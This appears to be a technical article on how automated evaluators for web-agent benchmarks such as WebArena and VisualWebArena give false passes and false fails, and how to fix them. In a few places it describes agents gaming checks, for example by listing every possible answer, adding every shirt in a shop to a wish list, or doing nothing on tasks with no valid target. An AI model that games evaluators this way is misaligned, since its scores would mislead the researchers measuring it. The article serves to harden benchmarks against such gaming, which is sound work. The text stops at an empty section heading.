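*Surfer 2*, a 2025 paper about a computer-use agent, replaces WebArena's text matching with the majority verdict from five separate calls to GPT-4.1. One aim was to stop the must_include check from passing wrong answers, since 176 WebArena tasks use it and only 45 use exact matching.

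If each of five judges were wrong 10% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be wrong in

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.9%

of cases. But five copies of one model are not independent. Voting removes errors that come and go between calls, and keeps any that GPT-4.1 makes every time. It also costs five calls for each answer, and scores obtained this way are no longer comparable with those from the original code.

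### Structured answers in WebArena-Verified

In *WebArena Verified*, El hattami, Thakkar and colleagues (2025) reviewed all 812 WebArena tasks and corrected evaluators and ambiguous instructions. Agents now return a small record with named fields in JSON, a standard data format, instead of a sentence. This avoids both searching for words and asking a second model.

In one task, the agent has to find the number of successful orders in each month from January to May 2023. ServiceNow's *Welcome to WebArena-Verified* explains that the agent has to state the type of task (retrieving data, changing something or navigating), whether it succeeded, and the data it found. The scoring program treats one field as months and another as numbers. It converts "Jan" and "March" to "january" and "march", and 12 to 12.0, and then requires the whole record to equal the expected one. An agent that lists every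 possible answer fails, because the extra entries make the records differ.

The other two fields prevent a different kind of false pass. In the original WebArena, an agent that was supposed to look up a value could pass some tasks just by reaching the right page, and so could an agent that happened to be on that page when it ran out of steps. Now the first agent fails if it reports the wrong type of task, and the second fails if it doesn't report success. For impossible tasks, the agent has to give a specific error, such as "not found", so an empty answer no longer passes.

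The instructions also had to change. One task asked for the "full address" of the airports near Niagara Falls, and agents wrote addresses in many different ways. ServiceNow's *v1.0.0*, a guide to the new data format, shows the revised task, which asks for the airport's name, state and zip code as separate fields. Some other research groups have left the benchmark unchanged and clarified the answer format for the agent instead, as *cotomi Act* did for WebArena's tasks.

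El hattami and colleagues tested one baseline agent, and the revision reduced its false fails by about 11%. They give no comparable figure for false passes. A single agent is weak evidence for the size of the effect, which depends on how that agent tends to phrase its answers.

Open-ended tasks changed the most. One original task was "What are the main criticisms of this product?" According to ServiceNow's *Removing LLM-Based Evaluation*, its replacement is to list the titles of all reviews with two stars or fewer. A program can check that list exactly, but the agent no longer has to work out what customers were complaining about, which was the harder part of the task.

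The new evaluators can also reject a success that an agent reaches in an unexpected way. For tasks that change something on a site, WebArena-Verified checks for a particular request from the browser to the server. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) describes an agent, Baya, that can create the requested forum post without sending that request, so the evaluator rejects the result. For those tasks, the researchers used the revised instructions with WebArena's older checks of the outcome.

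Tasks like the green hoodie one still need a visual judge. A benchmark could ask that judge for a structured reply, with one field for whether a shirt is visible and another for whether it is green. ServiceNow notes that modern language models rarely have trouble producing valid JSON. BLIP-2 is much older and did not benefit from examples in its prompt, so it would probably produce valid JSON unreliably. Adopting structured replies therefore means replacing the judge too, and any change in the scores could come from the new format or the new judge.

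### Comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no"

The matching step disappears entirely if the program uses the model's probabilities instead of its text. Forced choice does this by taking the more likely of "yes" and "no". Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation*, use the probability itself as a score. They designed their measure, VQAScore, to test whether a generated image i shows what a text t describes:

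VQAScore(i, t) = P("Yes" | i, q(t))

The question q(t) is "Does this figure show '{t}'? Please answer yes or no." On two benchmarks of tricky image descriptions, VQAScore did two to five times as well as earlier measures such as CLIPScore, which compares an image and a text without asking a question.

The formula leaves open what to do with the probability that goes to other words. *EvalMuse-40K* (2024), a benchmark for evaluating image generators, uses only the two answers that matter:

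P = exp(L_yes) / (exp(L_yes) + exp(L_no))

where L_yes and L_no are the model's raw scores for "Yes" and "No". This is the same as dividing the probability of "yes" by the sum of the two probabilities. The choice can reverse a verdict, as two invented cases show. Both use the question "Is this shirt green?"

| Picture | Most likely reply | P("yes") | P("no") | VQAScore | Share of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
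| A green shirt | "green" (0.40) | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.88 |
| A hat | "hat" (0.90) | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.67 |

With a pass mark of 0.5, VQAScore rejects the green shirt, while the share of "yes" accepts both the shirt and the hat. Substring matching rejects both. A pass mark of 0.2 for VQAScore would get both cases right, but someone has to choose the pass mark using pictures that people have labelled, and choose it again whenever the model or the prompt changes. The method also needs the model's probabilities, which a company offering the model online may not provide.

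*EvalMuse-40K* also asks each question in two ways: whether the answer is the right one, and whether it is the wrong one. If P_T and P_F are the probabilities that the model affirms each, the score is

S = (P_T + 1 − P_F) / 2

One check is to ask each question and its negation, then average the probability of "yes" to the first with one minus the probability of "yes" to the second. A model that answers yes to everything with a probability of 0.9 gets (0.9 + 1 − 0.9) / 2 = 0.5, which is no evidence either way. The check takes two calls per question and exposes a judge that agrees with whatever it is asked, but it doesn't help with a judge that consistently mistakes navy for green.

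Newer experiments suggest that using probabilities helps, but not always by much. *DEPICT* (Ramos, Silva and colleagues, 2026) compared several scoring methods on one model, Qwen3.5-27B, against people's ratings of how well images matched their captions. Agreement was measured by rank correlation, where 1 means that the method and the people put the images in the same order. A method that matches the text "yes" reached 0.55, 0.67 and 0.59 on three sets of ratings, while one that uses the probability of "yes" reached 0.55, 0.76 and 0.64. The two methods also asked different questions, so the probabilities may not explain the whole difference.

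The advantage of using probabilities was clearest on Winoground, a test in which a program matches two similar images with two similar captions. Accuracy in choosing the right caption rose from 52% to 76%. A plain "yes" to both captions is a tie, which probabilities can break. An evaluator deciding whether one shirt is green gains less, because it isn't comparing two candidates.

Ramos and colleagues also found a failure that probabilities alone don't fix. Both methods assume that "yes" is always the right answer. If a caption describes a street without cars and the question is "Are there cars?", a faithful image gets a low score. On a test of captions with negations, the text-matching method chose correctly 35% of the time and the probability method only 19%. Ramos and colleagues had the model answer each question twice, once from the image and once from the caption alone, and scored the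 agreement between the answers:

a = p_image × p_caption + n_image × n_caption

where p is the probability of "yes" and n the probability of "no". Accuracy rose to 88%. VisualWebArena's annotators set the expected answer for each question by hand, so they can simply expect "no". With probabilities they could do that safely, without the risk that "I don't know" counts as a match.

Replacing the model can matter more than changing how the program uses its output. Switching from Lin and colleagues' 2024 model to Qwen3.5-27B, with VQAScore's formula unchanged, raised the correlations from 0.55 to 0.70, from 0.70 to 0.74 and from 0.48 to 0.66. The formula only measures how strongly a model favours "yes". If the model is asked whether a navy shirt is green and gives "yes" a probability of 0.97, the shirt passes at any reasonable pass mark.

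## Errors from combining several images and questions

The evaluator for the polo-shirt task sends BLIP-2 two questions about each photograph, and the wish list may hold several products. Three photographs produce six replies, which the evaluator has to combine into a single score of 1 or 0. Combining them can produce the wrong score even if all six replies are right.

### Three rules for combining the replies

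Let yᵢⱼ be 1 if the reply about image i contains the expected answer to question j, and 0 otherwise. An evaluator could combine these results in at least three ways:

- The any-image rule requires a matching image for each question, but different questions can have different images: score = ∏ⱼ maxᵢ yᵢⱼ.
- The same-image rule requires one image that matches on all the questions: score = maxᵢ ∏ⱼ yᵢⱼ.
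- The every-image rule requires all the images to match on all the questions: score = ∏ᵢ ∏ⱼ yᵢⱼ.

Suppose the wish list holds a red polo shirt and a green T-shirt. BLIP-2 correctly answers "yes" when asked whether the red shirt is a polo shirt and when asked whether the T-shirt is green. Under the any-image rule, both questions have a match, so the attempt passes even though the list has no green polo shirt. The table compares the rules on this list and three others, again assuming that BLIP-2 makes no mistakes.

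| Wish list | Any image | Same image | Every image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green polo shirt | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Red polo shirt and green T-shirt | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Green polo shirt and blue mug | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Empty | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The every-image rule passes an empty list because no image in it fails. Most programming languages treat "all items match" as true for an empty list, so the code needs to check separately that it found at least one image.

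According to Andrade and colleagues, when a task was to navigate to a page with a picture of some object, VisualWebArena's original evaluators ran BLIP-2 on all the images on the page and passed the attempt if any of them matched. With a single question, the any-image and same-image rules give the same result. Neither this description nor Koh and colleagues' definition specifies whether two questions have to match the same image. The two-shirts case is therefore a possible fault of such a design, not a documented error in the benchmark.

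The right rule depends on the instruction. The polo-shirt task needs only one suitable product, so the same-image rule fits. But if the task is to remove all red shirts from the wish list, the evaluator has to check everything that remains. If the question is "Is this shirt red?" and the expected answer is "no", either of the more lenient rules would give the reward for a single green shirt, even with ten red ones still on the list. The every-image rule is correct for this task, and it should count an empty list as a success.

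An agent can still beat the same-image rule by adding every shirt in the shop to the wish list, because one of them is probably a green polo shirt. If the user asked for one item, the evaluator also has to count how many the agent added.

### How errors grow with more images and questions

Let f be the chance that BLIP-2 wrongly answers "yes" about an image that doesn't match. If there are n such images and the errors are independent, BLIP-2 rejects all of them with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The chance of at least one false "yes" is therefore

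P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If there is one question and no image on the page matches, this is also the chance of a false pass under the any-image rule. The error rates in this table are illustrative.

| Images on the page | f = 1% | f = 5% | f = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 5 | 5% | 23% | 41% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% | 65% |
| 20 | 18% | 64% | 88% |

A judge that is right 95% of the time on single images would pass most of the 20-image pages that it should reject. To wrongly pass only 5% of those pages, it would need a per-image error rate f of about 0.26%, or one error in 390 images.

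The same-image rule also lowers the chance of a false pass here. Suppose a wish list holds ten products, none of them green and none of them a polo shirt, and f is 5% for both questions. Under the any-image rule, the chance of a false pass is (1 − 0.95¹⁰)² ≈ 16%. Under the same-image rule, BLIP-2 has to make both mistakes about the same photograph, so the chance falls to 1 − (1 − 0.05²)¹⁰ ≈ 2.5%.

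Extra questions have a cost, because a correct item has to pass all of them. If BLIP-2 correctly answers "yes" 90% of the time, one correct item passes three questions with probability

0.9³ ≈ 73%

So the judge would fail more than a quarter of the successful attempts. To pass 95% of them, it would need to answer each question correctly about 98.3% of the time. Under the every-image rule, if the user asked for two shirts and the agent chose two good ones, all six answers must be correct for the attempt to pass, which happens only 53% of the time.

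Under the any-image rule, other images can hide some of these false fails. If nine unrelated images accompany the correct item and each has a 5% chance of a false "yes" on each question, the chance of passing all three questions rises from 73% to about 82%. The additional passes come from mistakes about the wrong images, so someone who measured only how many successes the judge recognises would wrongly conclude that it had improved.

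### Why errors on similar images are not independent

The formulas assume that mistakes about different images are independent. That is unrealistic for a page of search results, which might show ten turquoise shirts photographed in the same way. If BLIP-2 mistakes one for green, it will probably make the same mistake about the others. Shops also reuse photographs, and a model that generates text without random sampling always gives the same reply to the same picture and question.

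If all ten images on a page are copies of one picture, the chance of at least one false "yes" is 5%. If no two errors occur on the same page, the chance is 10 × 5% = 50%. The 40% in the table lies between these limits.

Errors can also cluster on certain pages. Suppose BLIP-2 is wrong about half of the images on one page in ten, where the products are hard to tell apart, and never wrong elsewhere. Its average error rate is still 5% per image, but only about 10% of ten-image pages have a false "yes". However, the same pages are affected every time, so rerunning the benchmark doesn't average the errors out.

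Replies to different questions about one photograph are also linked. BLIP-2 answers all of them from the same 32 vectors, and a dark or blurred picture can spoil every answer. If each of three questions is answered correctly 90% of the time, a correct item can pass anywhere from 70% to 90% of the time, depending on how much the errors coincide. If false "yes" replies also tend to coincide, the same-image rule protects less against misread pictures than you would expect from the 2.5%. The rule still rejects the red polo shirt and green T-shirt, because that case involves no misreading.

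Andrade and colleagues found that a model's errors can repeat strongly when the input stays the same. They had a large multimodal model judge each VisualWebArena trajectory eight times and took the majority verdict. Single verdicts were correct for 92% of the true successes, and majority verdicts for 93%. If the eight verdicts had been independent, each with a 92% chance of being correct, the majority would have been correct for over 99%. For true failures, majority verdicts were correct 40% of the time, compared with 41% for single verdicts.

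### When the evaluator picks the wrong images

Even a perfect vision-language model can't give the right score if the evaluator sends it the wrong images. This error can cause a false pass or a false fail, depending on whether one match is enough to pass.

| Fault | If one match is enough | If every image must match | Prevention |
|---|---|---|---|
| An item from an earlier run is still there | False pass if it matches | False fail if it doesn't match | Reset the site and compare with the starting state |
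| The locator collects logos, adverts or thumbnails | False pass if one gets a "yes" | False fail if one gets a "no" | Select images only from the relevant part of the page |
| The locator misses the agent's item | False fail | False pass if the item is wrong | Test the locator on known successes and failures |
| An image fails to load | False fail | False pass if the code skips a wrong item | Wait, retry, then report an error instead of a score |
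| The site's layout has changed | False fail if no image is found | False pass if no image is found | Require the expected page elements to be present |

Items left over from earlier runs can cause the two-shirts error even when the agent adds only one shirt. If an earlier run left a red polo shirt on the wish list, an agent that adds a green T-shirt passes under the any-image rule. Opening the latest order instead of the wish list doesn't fully solve this. If an earlier agent bought the right red blanket and the current agent buys nothing, the latest order is still the earlier agent's, which has the expected product code and colour.

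VisualWebArena runs its sites in Docker containers, which are packaged copies of software that can be restored to their original state. Andrade and colleagues found that the original code tied task settings to particular containers, which interfered with proper resets. A full run of the 910 tasks took about 68 hours without resets and 90.5 hours with them, which gives researchers a reason to skip them. The group's revised version resets by default, runs five copies of the environment in parallel and takes about 12 hours.

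BrowserGym, a software suite for testing web agents, has an unofficial port of VisualWebArena that can trigger a full reset remotely. Resetting the server may still leave old data in the browser. Andrade and colleagues traced some faulty trajectories recorded with BrowserGym to cookies and session data that the software had not renewed between tasks.

Operators can catch many of these problems by running the evaluator once before the agent starts. If it already returns 1, a leftover item or a logo is satisfying the questions, and any agent could pass. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), a review of how researchers test computer-use agents, notes that VisualWebArena's tasks were written without automated checks for whether they are feasible, trivial or out of date.

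Thumbnails caused false passes on the navigation tasks. The image search covered many small, unrelated pictures, some outside the visible part of the page, and BLIP-2 often answered "yes" for at least one. The evaluators also didn't check that the agent had reached the right kind of page, such as a post's comments section, so an agent could pass by stopping on a forum page that happened to show a suitable thumbnail. Andrade and colleagues added checks for addresses and page elements shared by all the correct pages, so that the stricter test would not reject good attempts.

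One of Koh and colleagues' tasks shows why a page's topic is not enough to establish what its pictures contain. The agent had to open the comments on a post with a picture of a keyboard. A GPT-4 agent that received only text couldn't identify such a post, so it opened the most popular one in a forum about mechanical keyboards. The attempt failed because that post's picture had no keyboard in it. If a thumbnail elsewhere on the page had shown a keyboard, the judge could have wrongly passed the attempt.

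Sometimes the evaluator opens the wrong page. *AgentOccam* (2024), a paper about a web agent, reports this for a WebArena task on the Reddit site. The error normally causes a false fail, though the wrong page could contain a matching picture by chance. Another problem occurs when the evaluator checks the last page the agent visited. Some VisualWebArena tasks asked the agent to find an item but didn't say it had to finish on that item's page, so an agent that found the item and stopped on the search results would fail. Andrade and colleagues added this requirement to the instructions.

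Slow pages cause similar errors, since a correct product may be listed before its photograph has loaded. The revised environment waits for pages to finish loading, which is more reliable than a fixed delay that may be too short on a busy server. If the image still doesn't load, the attempt needs another check, since there would be no evidence for a score of either 1 or 0.

### Checking one item at a time

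Many of these faults disappear if the evaluator first works out which items the agent added and then asks all the questions about each one separately. Let D be the set of items that are on the wish list at the end but were not there at the start, and let Iₖ be the photographs of item k. The score is then

score = max over k ∈ D of ∏ⱼ max over i ∈ Iₖ of yᵢⱼ

or 0 if D is empty. If an old red polo shirt is on the list and the agent adds a green T-shirt, D contains only the T-shirt, and the attempt fails. It also fails if the agent adds both shirts, because neither passes both questions. For a task that asks for one item, the evaluator can require D to contain exactly one.

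When a product has several pictures, grouping them by item is fairer than the same-image rule. One picture may show a shirt's collar and another the logo on its back, so neither is enough to answer questions about both. But if the pictures show the product in different colours, the evaluator also needs to check which colour the agent selected.

A reset is still useful with this method. If the right shirt was already on the wish list, the site may ignore an attempt to add it again. D would then be empty, and the agent would get a false fail.

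Text checks have to apply to the same item as the visual questions. To check for a green hoodie under $10, an evaluator might ask BLIP-2 whether any picture in the order shows a green hoodie and separately check whether any price is below $10. An order with a $40 green hoodie and a $6 pair of socks would pass because, as in the two-shirts error, different items satisfy the two checks.

A database query or a record of the browser's requests can identify the item more reliably than the page's layout. WebArena-Verified already checks browser requests, as ServiceNow's *Evaluation* explains. A visual benchmark could take the product's ID from a request and retrieve the product's photograph, so that BLIP-2 would answer only the question about appearance. The evaluator should also confirm the final state, because the agent may remove the item later.

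Comparing the start and end states doesn't help when the correct result is no change. In one type of VisualWebArena task, the agent must subscribe to every forum whose name starts with a given letter and whose top posts include a picture of a particular object. In some versions no forum qualifies, and the original evaluator checked only that the agent had added no subscriptions, so an agent that did nothing passed. Andrade and colleagues now also require the agent to have visited pages belonging to candidate forums, though an agent can still pass by opening those pages and ignoring the pictures.

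## What the vision model itself gets wrong

The vision model may misjudge the picture, so the score can be wrong even when the evaluator sends the right photograph, asks about one item at a time and interprets the reply correctly.

### How often the older models agreed with people

The closest test of VisualWebArena's judge comes from research on image generators. *TIFA* (2023) turns the text given to an image generator into questions, such as "Is the dog wet?", and has a vision-language model answer them about the generated picture. As a check, two people answered each of 1,029 questions about 126 images, and a third settled disagreements. BLIP-2 with Flan-T5-XL, the version VisualWebArena uses, matched the human answers 81.0% of the time. The best of the five models tested, mPLUG, reached 84.5%.

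If BLIP-2 answered each of the two questions in the polo-shirt task correctly 81% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get both right in 0.81² ≈ 66% of cases. *Davidsonian Scene Graph* (2023) shows that the real figure depends on the kind of question. It compared three models with human raters on images made from 1,060 prompts. InstructBLIP, a version of BLIP-2 further trained to follow instructions, matched the raters on 70.4% of the questions, and PaLI, a Google model, on 73.8%. These figures are lower than TIFA's partly because the questions were different and included many about artistic style.

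| What the question asks about | InstructBLIP matches people | PaLI matches people |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 78.8% | 83.6% |
| Presence of a whole object | 78.5% | 82.6% |
| Size | 67.6% | 72.4% |
| Number of objects | 63.6% | 67.4% |
| Type, such as aviator goggles | 53.7% | 55.5% |
| Material | 53.3% | 59.1% |
| Artistic style | 21.1% | 21.1% |
| Written text | 14.1% | 13.7% |

The polo-shirt task requires judging both type and colour, and the scores for these two attributes differ widely in this table. The scores in the last two rows are well below chance, so nearly all the errors there must go in the same direction.

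That direction is towards "yes". Averaged over three image generators, PaLI found 82.6% of the requested details in the pictures, and people found 62.8%. PaLI and the people disagreed on 26.2% of the questions. If b is the share of questions where only PaLI said "yes" and c the share where only the people did, then

b − c ≈ 0.198 and b + c ≈ 0.262, so b ≈ 0.23 and c ≈ 0.03

By this estimate, PaLI approved about 60% of the details that people said were missing (0.23 out of 0.372) and rejected only about 5% of the details that people could see. The estimate is rough because the published averages weight the questions slightly differently. But a judge with errors like these would produce many more false passes than false fails.

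All of these models are now out of date, and newer ones do much better on some of the abilities in the table but still do poorly on others.

### "Yes" to objects that are not there

Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, designed a test for this tendency called POPE. It asks questions of the form "Is there a chair in the image?" about photographs whose contents people have already listed. They used 500 photographs with six questions each. Half of the questions were about objects in the picture and half about absent ones, which they chose in three ways:

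- at random;
- from the most common objects in the whole collection ("popular");
- from the objects that most often appear together with those in the picture ("adversarial").

Because half of the objects are present, the published accuracy A and recall r are enough to work out how often a model wrongly answers "yes" about an absent object:

f = 1 + r − 2A

The original BLIP-2 was not in the test, but InstructBLIP was, and it did better than the other four models.

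| Absent objects | Accuracy | "Yes" when present | "Yes" when absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 89% | 94% | 16% |
| Popular | 81% | 94% | 31% |
| Adversarial | 74% | 93% | 45% |

Three of the other models, including LLaVA, answered "yes" to at least 95% of the questions. They still scored about 50% accuracy because half of the correct answers were "yes".

The rise from 16% to 45% suggests a mechanism. A model learns from its training images which objects often appear together, and when a picture is unclear it may answer from those associations. Li, Du and colleagues examined captions from four of the models. In pictures with a dining table, around 60% of the absent objects the captions mentioned were among the ten that most often accompany dining tables. A laptop, a mouse and a keyboard often appear together too, so a photograph of a laptop dock and a mouse might get a "yes" to "Is there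 a keyboard?" VisualWebArena's task about a post with a picture of a keyboard depends on that kind of question, and a forum about keyboards is full of pictures where a keyboard would be likely.

Davidsonian Scene Graph asks whether an object exists before asking about its colour. If there is no motorcycle, "Is the motorcycle blue?" has no sensible answer, so the program ignores the model's answer. This is worth copying, but the existence question is the kind used in POPE, and the model has the same tendency to answer "yes" to it.

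Newer tests still include questions about objects that aren't in the picture, such as 250 of the 2,480 counting questions in *HoloCount* (Deng, Qiao and Wan, 2026). Even the best of the more than 20 models tested did markedly worse on misleading questions and difficult images than on ordinary counting. Large multimodal models also tend to approve flawed attempts when they judge whole trajectories, a problem called agreement bias.

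### Questions with "not"

An annotator might want to check that a shirt has no logo, or that a room has no people in it. *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari et al., 2025) introduces NegBench, a benchmark that tests whether models can handle such negation. A model has to pick the correct description of an image from four options, such as "This image includes a person but not a fork", so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. On one set of photographs, CLIP chose correctly 82% of the time when the right description was affirmative and 3% when it was negative.

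CLIP can't serve as the judge in eval_vqa because it produces no text. It computes one vector for an image and one for a description, and measures how similar they are. Its vectors for "a dog" and "no dog" are nearly the same. LLaVA did much better on the negation benchmark NegBench, even though it uses an image encoder from CLIP. Alhamoud and colleagues suggest this is because its language model learned from ordinary text, which contains many negations. BLIP-2 also answers through a language model, so LLaVA is a better guide to its behaviour than CLIP is.

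Vision models that answer through a language model can still mishandle negation. For *NegVQA*, Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) negated existing questions about images, so that "Who wrote this book?" became "Who did not write this book?" Each question had two possible answers, so negating it made the other one correct. InstructBLIP-13B scored 67.0% on the original questions and 35.2% on the negated ones. A model that gave the same answers and ignored "not" would have scored 100 − 67.0 = 33.0% on the negated questions, so InstructBLIP seems to have ignored it almost every time. Qwen2-VL-72B, a much stronger model, fell from 92.2% to 72.7%. People scored 89% on a sample of 100 negated questions, and most of their errors came from a lack of specialist knowledge.

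Vision-language models likely mishandle negation because people usually describe what is in a picture, so the training data contains few negations. *Know-Thy-Not* (2026) cites a count showing that only 0.7% of the captions in LAION-400M, a large collection of captioned web images, contain a negation word. Zhang and colleagues found "not" in 1.1% of the conversations used to train LLaVA. When Alhamoud and colleagues trained CLIP on millions of extra captions with negations, its accuracy on one of their tests rose from 39% to 54%.

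Current language models have difficulty with negation even without an image. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, on questions and their negated versions. The models changed their answer in only 29% to 63% of cases, depending on the model. In the remaining cases, they repeated an answer that the negation had made wrong.

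An annotator can usually avoid the problem by wording the question without negation. "Is this shirt red?" with the expected answer "no" is safer than "Is this shirt not red?" with the expected answer "yes". Replacing "not" with another word may not be enough. *Skeleton-and-Strategy Prompting* (2026) treats phrases such as "missing from the table" as implicit negation, because the model still has to work out what is absent. "Is this shirt plain?" avoids both explicit and implicit negation.

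### Counting

Davidsonian Scene Graph found that even the best models of 2023 could not count reliably to five. PaLI was wrong about 40% of the time. A model can recognise a chair from its overall appearance, but to count chairs it has to separate them and keep track of which ones it has already counted. BLIP-2 has to do this from 32 vectors, and there is no guarantee that each object has its own vector.

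Current models count simple, clearly separated objects well. In *Give the Model a Finger* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the exact number of dots in 96% of artificial images. On photographs of 8 to 80 objects, it was exactly right 51% of the time and off by about three on average. GPT-5 mini scored only 61% to 69%, depending on the set-up, on photographs of 2 to 10 objects, the range most relevant to shopping tasks.

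A few very bad counts can dominate the average error. *Are Image Generators Zero-Shot Perceivers?* (2026) reports average counting errors of 4.4 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 6.7 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 8.6 for GPT-5.4. Gemini's root-mean-square error, which gives large mistakes more weight, was 23.7, more than five times its average error. Most of its counts must therefore have been much closer than the worst ones.

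Mirrors cause a different kind of mistake. A second-hand seller's photo of a jacket in front of a mirror may show two views of one jacket. *PhysCount* (Lu, Lv and colleagues, 2026) collected 546 photographs with mirrors or glass and asked 40 models about both the visible views and the physical objects. One picture shows five views of cats but only four cats, because one is also reflected.

The questions came in groups of about seven, each group about one kind of object in one picture. Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model, answered every question correctly in 13.4% of the groups, compared with 3.4% for GPT-6 Astra and 96% for people. Gemini's count of the physical objects was off by 2.0 on average, and people's by 0.02. Lu and colleagues chose these scenes because they are misleading, so the error rate on ordinary product photographs should be much lower. But the gap between people and the best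 models is still too large to treat counting as solved.

For a task such as "buy two green shirts", the evaluator should count the items in the order with code and ask the model only about their appearance. The model needs to count objects only when the task specifies how many should appear in the picture, as in "find the listing with four chairs".

### Small text and fine detail

Koh and colleagues estimate that 17.1% of VisualWebArena's tasks require reading text in an image. BLIP-2 receives a 224-pixel copy of each image. Small text is probably illegible at that size, so the model may have no evidence for its answer.

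When older models couldn't read the text in an image, they usually answered "yes" instead of saying so. One prompt in Davidsonian Scene Graph asked for a panda giving a presentation with the text "Diffusion Models", and the generated picture had the wrong letters on the screen. When asked whether the text said "Diffusion Models", people answered "no" and PaLI answered "yes". The paper reports that PaLI almost always said "yes" if there was any text in the picture. Image generators of the time usually misspelled text, so PaLI's answers to text questions matched human answers only 14% of the time. The match should be higher on real photographs, which rarely have garbled lettering, but a judge that says "yes" to any text would still approve a mug with the wrong slogan.

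Newer models have improved most at reading text. On Zhang and colleagues' text-reading questions, before the questions were negated, InstructBLIP-13B scored 68.1% and Qwen2-VL-72B scored 99.0%, where guessing would give 50%. Consistent with this, Ye and colleagues reported 95.5% for GPT-5.4 on scanned documents, even before they corrected scoring mistakes.

Higher resolution helps only if the problem is a lack of visible detail. Lu and colleagues found that higher resolution made more of the evidence in their mirror scenes accessible but barely increased the number of groups a model answered entirely correctly. Replacing BLIP-2 with a high-resolution model should greatly reduce an evaluator's errors about labels and logos, but not necessarily its errors in counting jackets.

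### Attributes on which people disagree

Some questions have no clear right answer. In the phone-case task, a smoky plastic case might let a little light through. One person would call it opaque and another would not, even though both can see the picture clearly. Davidsonian Scene Graph's raters disagreed with the models, and with each other, about whether objects were "made of alloy" or "roundish" and whether a painting was "highly detailed". Such disagreement is one reason the table's figures for material and style are low.

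Disagreement among people limits how well any judge can do. If 60% of people would call a certain case opaque, a judge can agree with a randomly chosen person at most 60% of the time on that case, by answering "yes", and a better vision model can't raise that limit.

High scores on new benchmarks don't show that models handle ambiguous cases well, because benchmark designers tend to leave them out. Deng and colleagues removed questions with vague wording or ambiguous evidence, so that each remaining question had a single correct number. Lu and colleagues kept only scenes where a careful person could determine the count.

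An annotator can make a question less vague by asking about something visible. "Can you see the phone's colour through the case?" is easier to answer consistently than "Is this case opaque?", although it also decides for the user what "opaque" means. If people still disagree about some products, it is fairest to exclude those products from the task or accept either answer.

### When the captioner is also the judge

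In VisualWebArena, BLIP-2-T5XL both serves as the judge for image questions and writes the image captions for the baseline agents, so the same misreading can lead an agent to choose the wrong shirt and the judge to accept it. Koh and colleagues gave these captions even to agents that processed the screenshots themselves, such as GPT-4V. Asking BLIP-2 about the same photograph again adds little evidence, because its answer and the caption depend on the same 32 vectors computed from it.

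Li, Du and colleagues tested whether InstructBLIP's captions agree with its answers about which objects are in a picture. Its captions mentioned 664 objects, and it answered "yes" every time they asked whether one of these was in the picture. None of the 1,303 objects for which it answered "no" appeared in its captions. They present this as evidence that POPE measures what a model perceives. It also means that a model of this kind is almost useless for checking its own captions. The test covered only the presence of objects, so the answers may be less consistent with the captions on details such as the colour of a shirt.

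This consistency makes the judge less accurate on the items agents choose than on items in general. In an invented example, a shop has 100 green shirts and 900 in other colours. The captioner calls 90 of the green shirts and 45 (5%) of the others "green". An agent that picks at random among the 135 shirts captioned "green" gets a wrong one a third of the time.

Now suppose the same model is the judge, and it also answers "yes" for 5% of all the non-green shirts. Suppose these are 36 of the 45 it captioned wrongly and 9 of the other 855. The chance of a false "yes" is then 45/900 = 5% for a random non-green shirt, but 36/45 = 80% for a non-green shirt that the agent selected.

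The table compares this shared judge with an unrelated model whose errors are independent of the captioner's. The assumed approval rates for the green shirts the agent picks are 95% for the shared judge and 90% for the unrelated one.

| | Same model as captioner | Unrelated model |
|---|---|---|
| False "yes" on a random non-green shirt | 5% | 5% |
| False "yes" on a non-green shirt the agent picked | 80% | 5% |
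| True success rate | 67% | 67% |
| Success rate according to the judge | 90% | 62% |

On random shirts, both judges would have the same rate of false passes, and a tester might prefer the shared one for its higher recall. Only a test on shirts that agents had picked would reveal the difference.

More generally, suppose the captioner and the judge each wrongly approve a share f of the unsuitable items, and their errors have a correlation of ρ. The chance that the judge approves an unsuitable item that the captioner also approved is

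P = f + ρ(1 − f)

With f = 5%, this is 5% if the errors are independent and 33.5% if their correlation is 0.3. The 80% in the example corresponds to a correlation of about 0.79. Even a moderate correlation therefore changes the result much more than a small change in f does.

Even when the agent has its own vision model, the judge will still err more often on the items the agent chooses than on random ones. An agent looking for green shirts will seldom pick a bright red one by mistake, but it may well pick a turquoise one, and turquoise shirts are also harder for the judge.

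### Using other models as judges

Using a judge from a different model family lowers ρ, though probably not to zero, because different models often learn from the same images and captions. Li, Du and colleagues studied four models from different groups and found that all of them tended to invent the same common objects.

TIFA compared the scores that five models gave to the same images and found correlations above 0.6 between every pair. These correlations don't show whether the models make the same mistakes, since good judges should also agree about good and bad images. Measuring how often two models are wrong about the same image requires human labels.

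The judge also has to use a different model from each of the many agents a benchmark tests. If GPT-6 Astra replaced BLIP-2 as the judge, agents built on GPT-6 Astra would then be the ones sharing a model with the judge, which could give them an unfair advantage over the others.

A panel of models from several families reduces dependence on any one of them. If three judges each wrongly approve 5% of unsuitable items and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about 0.7% of the time. But if 4% of the items are turquoise shirts that all three wrongly approve, and only the remaining errors are independent, the majority is still wrong about 4% of the time. In that case, the panel removes little more than the errors that only one judge makes.

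Requiring all three to answer "yes" rejects more unsuitable items but also more suitable ones. It may be more useful to accept unanimous verdicts and have a person check the rest. Running several small models takes little time. In TIFA's tests, BLIP-2 took 0.73 seconds per question and mPLUG, GIT and OFA took about 0.25 seconds each, so running all four would take about 1.5 seconds per question.

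### Opposite questions and control images

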